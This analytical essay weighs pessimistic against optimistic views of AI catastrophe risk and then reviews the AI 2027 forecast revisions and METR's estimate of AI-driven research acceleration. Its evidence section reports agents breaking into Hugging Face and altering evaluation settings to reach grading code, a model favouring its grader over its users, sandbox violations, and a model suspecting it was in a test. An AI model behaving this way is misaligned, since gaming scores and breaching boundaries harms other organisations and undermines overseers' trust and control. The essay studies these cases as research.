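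He illustrated the problem with a story that he admits may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified 100 photographs it had never seen. It then failed the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

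Yudkowsky wrote that novices think of the task as forcing an AI to obey, whereas "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He argued that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". This passage is the best support for Barnett's side. Language models can now explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, so training data has conveyed much more than a reader of the essay would expect. Training data may still not settle cases that nobody has imagined, which were Yudkowsky's main concern.

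But the essay also says that an AI with a perfect concept of a smile, and smiles as its goal, "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", because while weak it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Good behaviour from a weak system therefore proves little. Yudkowsky published this argument fifteen years before GPT-4, so he did not invent it to explain away friendly chatbots. But the warning is hard to test, because he and an optimist would both expect weak systems to behave well.

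Soares's older statements mostly support Barnett. In 2016 he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. The first difficulty he identified was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

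MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the other side better support. It warned that building a system clever enough to work out people's goals would not be enough, because engineers must also make it pursue them. It also suggested that machines might learn values from data, much as they learn to recognise cats. GPT-4's success therefore surprised MIRI less than it would have surprised someone who expected programmers to write every value by hand.

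People on MIRI's side often quote the title of an essay by their colleague Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett points out that the essay's genie does care about the goal its programmers gave it, and ignores only what they meant. So the essay is also partly about specification.

MIRI's clearest mistake was about timing. In 2010, someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's command of language before it could match humans at science. This matters because people may be able to use an AI's language skills to make it safer. For example, one commenter under Barnett's post suggests having AI systems reason in text that humans can read.

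Yudkowsky replied to the post that he had not, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Human values are complex, and engineers would have to get that complexity into the AI's goals as well as its predictions. Barnett accepted a commenter's restatement of his answer, which was that a short piece of code could now tell an AI to ask GPT what is good. One reply objected that a program could just as easily phone a random stranger and ask, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. The objection works against anyone who thinks GPT-4 solved the problem of making an AI care about what is good. It works less well against Barnett, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

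Yudkowsky also treated the new evidence as relevant. He described the rise of deep learning, which produces systems whose workings people can't easily understand, as a large update towards pessimism, and the central role of language models as a small update towards optimism.

The passages support Barnett on specification and Yudkowsky on understanding, but they don't settle how much MIRI's overall estimate should have changed. Suppose someone in 2015 saw a 70 percent chance that specification would be very hard and an 80 percent chance that caring would be. If they treated the two as independent and thought either would make alignment very hard, their overall estimate would be 94 percent. If GPT-4 then lowered the first figure to 20 percent, the overall estimate would fall only to 84 percent. Someone who had started with 40 percent for caring would drop from 82 percent to 52. Soares has said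 that he long considered "the lion's share" of the problem to be pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all, which would justify a small change. Without figures from the time, nobody can check whether MIRI changed its estimate too little.

### Does the optimistic view have a better test?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim is, strictly speaking, falsifiable. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive and in charge decades later. But this test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one.

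The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for a misuse of Popper's idea that scientific theories must be falsifiable. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian finds a similar asymmetry in every dispute and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on the view he dislikes, taking his own for granted until someone disproves it.

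Häggström's example is a dispute over whether people could build superintelligence by 2100. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, dismissed arguments that it was possible, saying they showed a "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who takes the reverse approach and assumes superintelligence is achievable until somebody demonstrates an insurmountable obstacle, such as a mathematical limit on how fast any program could find the right design. Neither approach is better justified than the other.

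Häggström was writing about whether superintelligence can be built, not whether it would kill people, but his criticism applies here too. The claim that AI will be fine is also about systems that don't exist yet. If pessimists and optimists both expect friendly chatbots until an AI could win a conflict with humans, friendly chatbots aren't evidence for either view. This symmetry doesn't make the two views equally probable, though. Barnett and colleagues argue for optimism from the record of technologies that people made safer by trial and error, and pessimists have to answer that argument.

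In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether science could settle the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Nobody should run a direct experiment unless they are already confident the hypothesis is false, and even indirect experiments usually require powerful AI, which increases the danger if the hypothesis is true.

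The alternative is a theoretical model, but a useful one would have to be complicated. Kovarik and colleagues compare it to a model of a rocket flight to the Moon. If one person objects that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the argument. A model of AI extinction needs several features for the same reason:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic building blocks. A model with one button for helping and another for harming would leave out the difficulty of defining either.
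- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle nearly everything around it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one possible way around its restrictions, such as influencing other agents or copying itself.

Each feature makes the model harder to analyse, and a model with all of them might be too complex for rigorous mathematics. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that a theory must be false if no experiment can settle it. It also makes near certainty of either doom or safety difficult to justify. Kovarik and colleagues leave open the possibility of splitting the problem into smaller parts and studying them separately.

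Some defenders of the pessimistic view excuse its lack of intermediate predictions with a comparison to chess, where anyone can predict that a strong program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. But a spectator would also expect the beginner to be losing pieces by the middle of the game. A confident theory about how something ends usually implies at least a little about what happens on the way.

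Kovarik, who shares MIRI's worry, has committed himself to a test of this kind. Commenting on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he wrote that he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) without extra filters on inputs or outputs. Developers could achieve that well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

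### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 there was little evidence of this sort to examine. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. In one well-known case, an AI in a boat-racing game went in circles because hitting the same targets repeatedly scored more points than finishing the race. But Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power for misaligned ends. Several of the six AI risk researchers she interviewed said that such evidence was only a small part of their reason for concern.

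She did report early signs that the problem might grow. In one experiment, when designers specified a goal badly, more capable systems strayed further from what the designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. This gives the two sides something to disagree about before superintelligence arrives. On the unintended-goals view, training produces goals that developers did not want, and these cause more trouble as systems improve. On the correctable view, the trouble resembles faults that developers already know, and they can keep reducing it by testing and retraining.

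In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed whose wishes it followed.

In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related episode in which five agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

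Anthropic's tests gave more encouraging results. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the figures. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how often a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test.

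| Evidence | Finding | View it made more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday compliance | People rarely if ever catch chatbots plotting to kill everyone (Barnett and colleagues) | Correctable, slightly |
| Reward-seeking | Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader (Højmark and colleagues) | Unintended goals |
| The July 2026 break-in | About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack (METR) | Unintended goals, fairly strongly |
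| Sandbox violations | 39 percent of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3 for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security) | Correctable |
| Suspicion of tests | The pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases (UK AI Security Institute) | Neither directly, but it weakens the sandbox result |

The o3 result complicates the slogan "you do get what you train for". Training rewarded whatever the grader approved, and the model became more inclined to please the grader. In one sense the developers got what they trained for, but they didn't get a model that put its users first. The experiment covered one training run without the safety training a released model would normally receive, so it can't show how strong the tendency is in ordinary products.

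The break-in is harder for optimists to explain. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, among the most plausible future risks, so they can fairly say the motive didn't surprise them. But hundreds of agents joining an attack on another organisation goes far beyond cheating at a programming task. It is also closer to the power-seeking that Hadshar could not find in 2023, although the agents apparently wanted access to get a better score, not to control people.

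OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the term Carlsmith had used for such events. The break-in should raise the probability of his premise that alignment is difficult. It provides less evidence about his later premises, since the damage was far below a trillion dollars and people remained in control.

Anyone who cites the break-in as evidence for the unintended-goals view must also count the fall in sandbox violations as evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can give misbehaviour more weight than good behaviour, because developers train models to behave well and misbehaviour happens despite that training. But they must still give good behaviour some weight. The correctable view predicts a drop like the one from 39 percent to about 3 percent, which occurred in a model more capable than its predecessor.

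The size of this update depends on whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that developers corrected the problem and that the model still has unwanted goals. They give a drop this large an 80 percent chance if developers corrected the problem, and a 20 percent chance if the model has unwanted goals but can't tell when it is being watched. Seeing the drop then lowers their probability of unwanted goals from 50 to 20 percent. If a model with unwanted goals could often recognise a test, the chance of the drop might be 60 percent, and their probability would fall only to 43 percent.

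Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A capable model with good motives might notice the same clues, so the suspicion isn't evidence of bad motives. The 96 percent figure comes from tests other than Anthropic's sandbox, so it doesn't prove that the model recognised the sandbox.

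### No catastrophe, but some misbehaviour

In 2025 and 2026, some AI systems misbehaved seriously, but humans did not lose control of the world. To see how this affects the debate, we can divide each side in two. Some pessimists might expect catastrophe from systems at today's level, while others might expect it only from more capable ones. Some optimists might expect AI to be easy to make safe, while others might expect serious incidents that developers learn to prevent. The probabilities below are illustrative.

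| View | Before | Probability of this record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from today's systems | 10% | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe from stronger systems | 30% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Serious incidents, but correctable | 30% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Easy to make safe | 30% | 0.1 | 7.5% |

The two extreme views lose most of their probability, and the two moderate ones gain equally. The total probability of catastrophe rises from 40 to 47.5 percent, even though no catastrophe occurred, because the misbehaviour is such strong evidence against the view that safety is easy. The total could fall instead for someone who started with more confidence in immediate disaster and less in easy safety.

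Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe from stronger systems, while Barnett and colleagues expect correctable incidents. The record so far provides little evidence for one view over the other. Pessimists should lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if models keep improving and violations stay rare even when the models can't tell a test from real work. Optimists should raise their estimates if violations return after each round of correction, or occur mainly where models think nobody is watching. If optimists treat every new incident as one more fault to fix, their theory will be as hard to test as the one Barnett and colleagues criticize.

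## AI 2027 and its changing dates

Barnett and colleagues complain that pessimists about AI predict too little about the years before superintelligence. By contrast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, with enough dates and figures for anyone to check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-author Eli Lifland have since revised their forecasts several times with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

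### The most likely year and the median

In the scenario, AI systems take over a leading company's programming and then its research. During 2027, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI systems kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that power would by default go to fewer than a hundred technology and government leaders.

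AI 2027 called its scenario a "best guess". The year 2027 was its authors' mode, meaning the single year they thought most likely, but they never predicted it with confidence. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the middle of 2029, and the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that 2028 will begin without AGI.

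By April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures he thought possible.

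The scenario's details were even less likely. In episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained that the team chose what seemed most likely on the big questions, such as timing and misalignment, and then had to invent specifics. They gave their fictional AI's exact goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, so a real AI with different goals would be only weak evidence against their general view.

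AI 2027 develops its scenario one period at a time, which may have made it too fast even for a scenario meant to show the most likely path. For example, reaching superintelligence might take six steps, each most likely to take four months but averaging eight because some get badly stuck. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step would finish the story in two years, although the average total is four years.

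### Four revisions in a year

The team uses several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The team uses AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

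*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) sets out the earlier forecasts. The later ones are in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
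| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | New model gives a date three to five years later than the April 2025 model |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo), from early 2032 to mid 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
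| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's January median of December 2030 is for AGI, while the November forecast of 2027 is for an AI researcher, so comparing them overstates the change. In less than three months, Kokotajlo went from giving a 50 percent chance of an AI researcher before 2029 to thinking it likely in 2027.

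In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo changed two estimates. Both concern the time horizon that the evaluator METR uses to measure AI, which is the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. Each remaining doubling takes six weeks less, so with eight left, the two changes together would bring the date forward by about a year and a half. That is how far he moved it, although the team's full model is more complicated than this calculation.

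In August the team added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The remaining time is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift is the weakest input. An experiment by METR found a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought it was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. Using 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

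### How the team graded itself

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so the rapid progress that the scenario places in 2027 would begin in late 2027 and last until mid 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved those dates to mid 2028 and mid 2030. They revised the 65 percent figure to about 75 percent in July, as more data came in, and to 70 to 90 percent in August.

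AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year, when the true figure was 81.

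OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted, although its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. But revenue and valuation are only indirect evidence about a takeoff driven by AI research. The speed-up that AI gives to software research is much closer to the scenario's main claim, and one critic pointed out that, by the AI 2027 team's own scoring, it had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The overall figure of 65 percent gave too favourable an impression of the part of the forecast that mattered most.

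Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category because they thought this was more informative. This gave a harsher result than weighting each prediction equally, which would have produced a mean of 75 percent.

AI 2027 also had to correct its graph of how time horizons would grow. The original curve contained an error and was steeper than a typical run of the model at the scenario's speed. AI was progressing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the faulty curve, but at 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the model. The corrected comparison is the fairer test of the model, but people who saw the original graph had reason to expect faster progress, and its authors are responsible for that.

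### A speed-up the model made very unlikely

METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR rounded this to about 2 and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

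Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. One way to get that number is to attribute 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. If AI accounted for only half of the doubling, its contribution would be about 1.4-fold. METR found only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included other developers' models, and 80 percent of that on the same scale would be about 1.3-fold.

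The team's August forecast put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. A surprise of this size should lower confidence in the model. Someone who had been 80 percent sure that the model was sound, and who thought such a speed-up had a 25 percent chance if it wasn't, should now be about 39 percent sure.

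It should also make them wonder whether METR's figure is right. A person who still trusted the model completely might think that METR would report a speed-up this large 60 percent of the time if it were real, and 10 percent of the time if the true figure were lower. Starting from a 4 percent chance that the speed-up is real, they should raise it to only 20 percent. Anyone who accepts METR's figure must already have doubted the model, or must consider the report much more reliable than those percentages imply.

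Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model. They consider changes to both its parameter values and its structure, and one of their leading explanations concerns coding by systems just short of an Automated Coder. But they call the analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

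The team also kept using the model, discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations give a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. This method is shaky because if a model gave the present only a one-in-25 chance, the few simulations that match it have unusual settings, and nobody has tested whether those settings predict anything else. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

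The forecast of 2027 has support beyond the filtered model. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The date based on how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them is mid 2028. These dates are fairly close, but they rely heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's staff or benchmarks overstate progress, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

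In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to produce METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She divides AI progress into growth in computing power and improvements in software. If AI speeds up only software, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 times once the easiest discoveries have been made.

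The same arithmetic helps explain why the report surprised people. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding. Even if it had doubled the speed of all research work, overall progress would have been only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A 1.7-fold speed-up needs labour to go four to six times as fast, even without allowing for discoveries getting harder. So either AI was helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo thought in August, or it is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guesses. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which supports METR's guess, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

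### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated purpose was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter either.

The redactions affect the two halves of the estimate differently. The public still has the benchmark index as evidence that progress sped up, although METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has kept internal.

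Outsiders have much less evidence for the claim that AI caused the speed-up, because METR's reasons are among the things Anthropic removed. Another possible explanation is a new training method, which can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

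METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also admitted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. These are reasons to take its judgement seriously, but readers still can't check all the evidence, just as Campbell's readers could check his arithmetic on oil but not his database. An outsider can reasonably bring their dates forward because of the report, but should move them less than someone who had seen the missing evidence and found it convincing.

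### The title, the model and the headlines

Critics of *AI 2027* fairly object to its title, because 2027 was already no longer the median forecast when the scenario was published. The authors added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely year, but by then far more people had seen the title than would see the note.

The title also makes it hard to judge how much credit the forecast deserves. According to the headline of the November 2026 update, the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all". If it does, the year in the scenario will have been right, but Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI will have been about three years too late. A fair score would depend on the probability the forecasters gave to 2027 at each date, and would rank them below someone who had given it a high probability throughout.

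Other critics objected that the 2025 model assumed time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, so its output mostly restated what its authors already believed. The authors defended much of the model but agreed to drop one argument for such growth, and accepted that a benchmark they had relied on fitted badly with the rest. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The August 2026 update also concedes the critics' larger point. It calls the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because people disagree about the shape of the curve and different shapes give vastly different dates. Uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which makes the forecast less dependent on the assumed shape of the curve.

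Newspapers made a different mistake when the dates moved later. *The Guardian*'s headline in January was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the new model's output at its median settings. Some had also mistaken Lifland's settings, then the default on the website, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

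The headline also made it easy to think the danger had shrunk, but a later date mainly affects Carlsmith's premise about feasibility. The coverage changed direction in November, when Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year". Next year is the early end of a range, and readers who remember only that year will be in the same position as those who remembered only 2027.

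### Whether the moves were principled

Judged by the standards drawn from the oil forecasts, the AI Futures Project does well on openness, since anyone can put their own numbers into its online model. Its dates have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then later to December 2030 by January 2026, and then earlier again. Nobody could have predicted the next revision from the last, as they could have if the date had only ever moved later.

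A forecaster can also revise too much. If someone updates by Bayes' rule from a starting probability p, the squares of all their changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). From 40 percent, that is 0.24. If they go from 40 percent to 15 and then up to 50, the squares add up to 0.185, and they should expect another 0.25 before the question is settled, for a total of 0.435. One such path could be the result of surprising news, but a habit of them would mean that the forecaster overreacts to new evidence.

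The November revision's main weakness is that its range is too narrow. In August, Lifland gave an 80 percent chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. Three months later, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, normally a later milestone, was likely in 2027. The team had just learned that its model could be badly wrong, which was a reason to widen the forecast in both directions, even though strong evidence can justify a large move and any range narrows as an event gets close.

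It is harder to say whether their estimated probability of catastrophe moved with the dates, because the January post traces their medians for AGI back to 2018 but gives no matching history for that probability. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and called for a pause.

If extra time helps people make AI safe, the risk estimate should change somewhat when the forecast date does. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 40 percent if the AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, 30 percent if it arrives from 2028 to 2030, and 20 percent if it comes later. If the probabilities of those periods are 10, 40 and 50 percent, the total risk is 26 percent. If they are 60, 25 and 15 percent, it is about 35 percent. Anyone who raises their estimate because the date is nearer should also have lowered it when the date moved later.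 The authors' call for a pause implies that they think time matters, so their estimate should have fallen slightly in 2025, but they have not published figures that would show whether it did.

The lack of a disaster so far should have had very little effect on the AI 2027 forecasters' estimate, because their scenario puts the danger after AI has automated its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Companies set such thresholds below the level they consider dangerous, so both the forecasters and their critics should have expected models to cross this one without incident.

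### The condition about a slowdown

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition was stated in advance, and it is reasonable because forecasting what technology allows is different from forecasting what governments and companies will choose.

The November condition could still be used to excuse a missed forecast, because "substantial" has no definition. A developer might delay one release for two months of safety tests, or keep a model for internal use while training the next. If 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, a defender could call either one a substantial slowdown and say the forecast didn't apply. The wording has also changed since August, when the forecasts assumed that development would go "as fast as is technically feasible". A company that ran short of money would arguably break the August condition but not the November one, since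 it would not have slowed down on purpose.

The authors could prevent this by saying now what would count as a slowdown, such as the leading companies halting the training of new frontier models for at least three months. They could also give an overall forecast that covers both cases. For example, someone might see a 20 percent chance of a slowdown, and a chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 of 10 percent with a slowdown and 60 percent without one. Their overall forecast is then 50 percent, which others can score whether or not a slowdown happens.

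Even if a slowdown came late in 2027, most of the year could still be used to test the forecast. If AI were still speeding up progress 1.7-fold when the slowdown began, the forecast would already look doubtful, since it depends on that speedup growing. If only some companies slowed down, progress at the others would show whether the milestone had been within reach.

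## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign named in advance

The AI Futures Project gave its milestones dates and then had to move them. Other people had warned, without giving a date, that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of danger. The proof arrived in November 2026, about nine years before forecasters expected it, and no catastrophe has followed. People had used the hypothesis to make quite different points over the years, so this is a less clean test of the warning than it looks.

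### From a story about resources to a sign of danger

The idea comes from a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their 2003 textbook that Minsky had "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

Yudkowsky discussed a similar scenario, called "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Someone asks an AI to solve the problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged purely for computing, "exterminating humanity along the way". The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tentatively traces this version to Minsky. Williams notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the computronium version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

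In these stories, the Riemann hypothesis stands for any hard task that sounds harmless. They illustrate how power helps with almost any objective, a point Carlsmith also makes.

In 2001 Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to dismantle the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He was writing about an AI whose designers had built its goals around people's wishes, and he thought that an AI clever enough to do this would notice that nobody wanted it. He also expected many smaller mistakes in the laboratory first, so "we won't be blindsided". He saw a remaining danger that someone might make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". By 2025 he was far less hopeful that early mistakes would help, and he and Soares argued that methods tested on weak systems would have to work on the first try with strong ones.

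A different idea is that a proof would show how dangerous AI had become, and its clearest dated statements are from 2024. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". On 22 December 2024 Yudkowsky posted a message that, according to Snider, named a solution as a dangerous threshold.

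After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had been naming it as a warning sign for three decades. The hypothesis had appeared in stories about AI risk for that long, but Minsky's machine and the AI of 2001 were examples of how a goal could go wrong, not measures of AI capability. Memory is also an unreliable guide to such early examples. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) admits that he had meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another one, until he checked and found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead.

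### A proof nine years early

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the estimate and the actual count of primes up to N never grows much faster than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million.

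On 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages.

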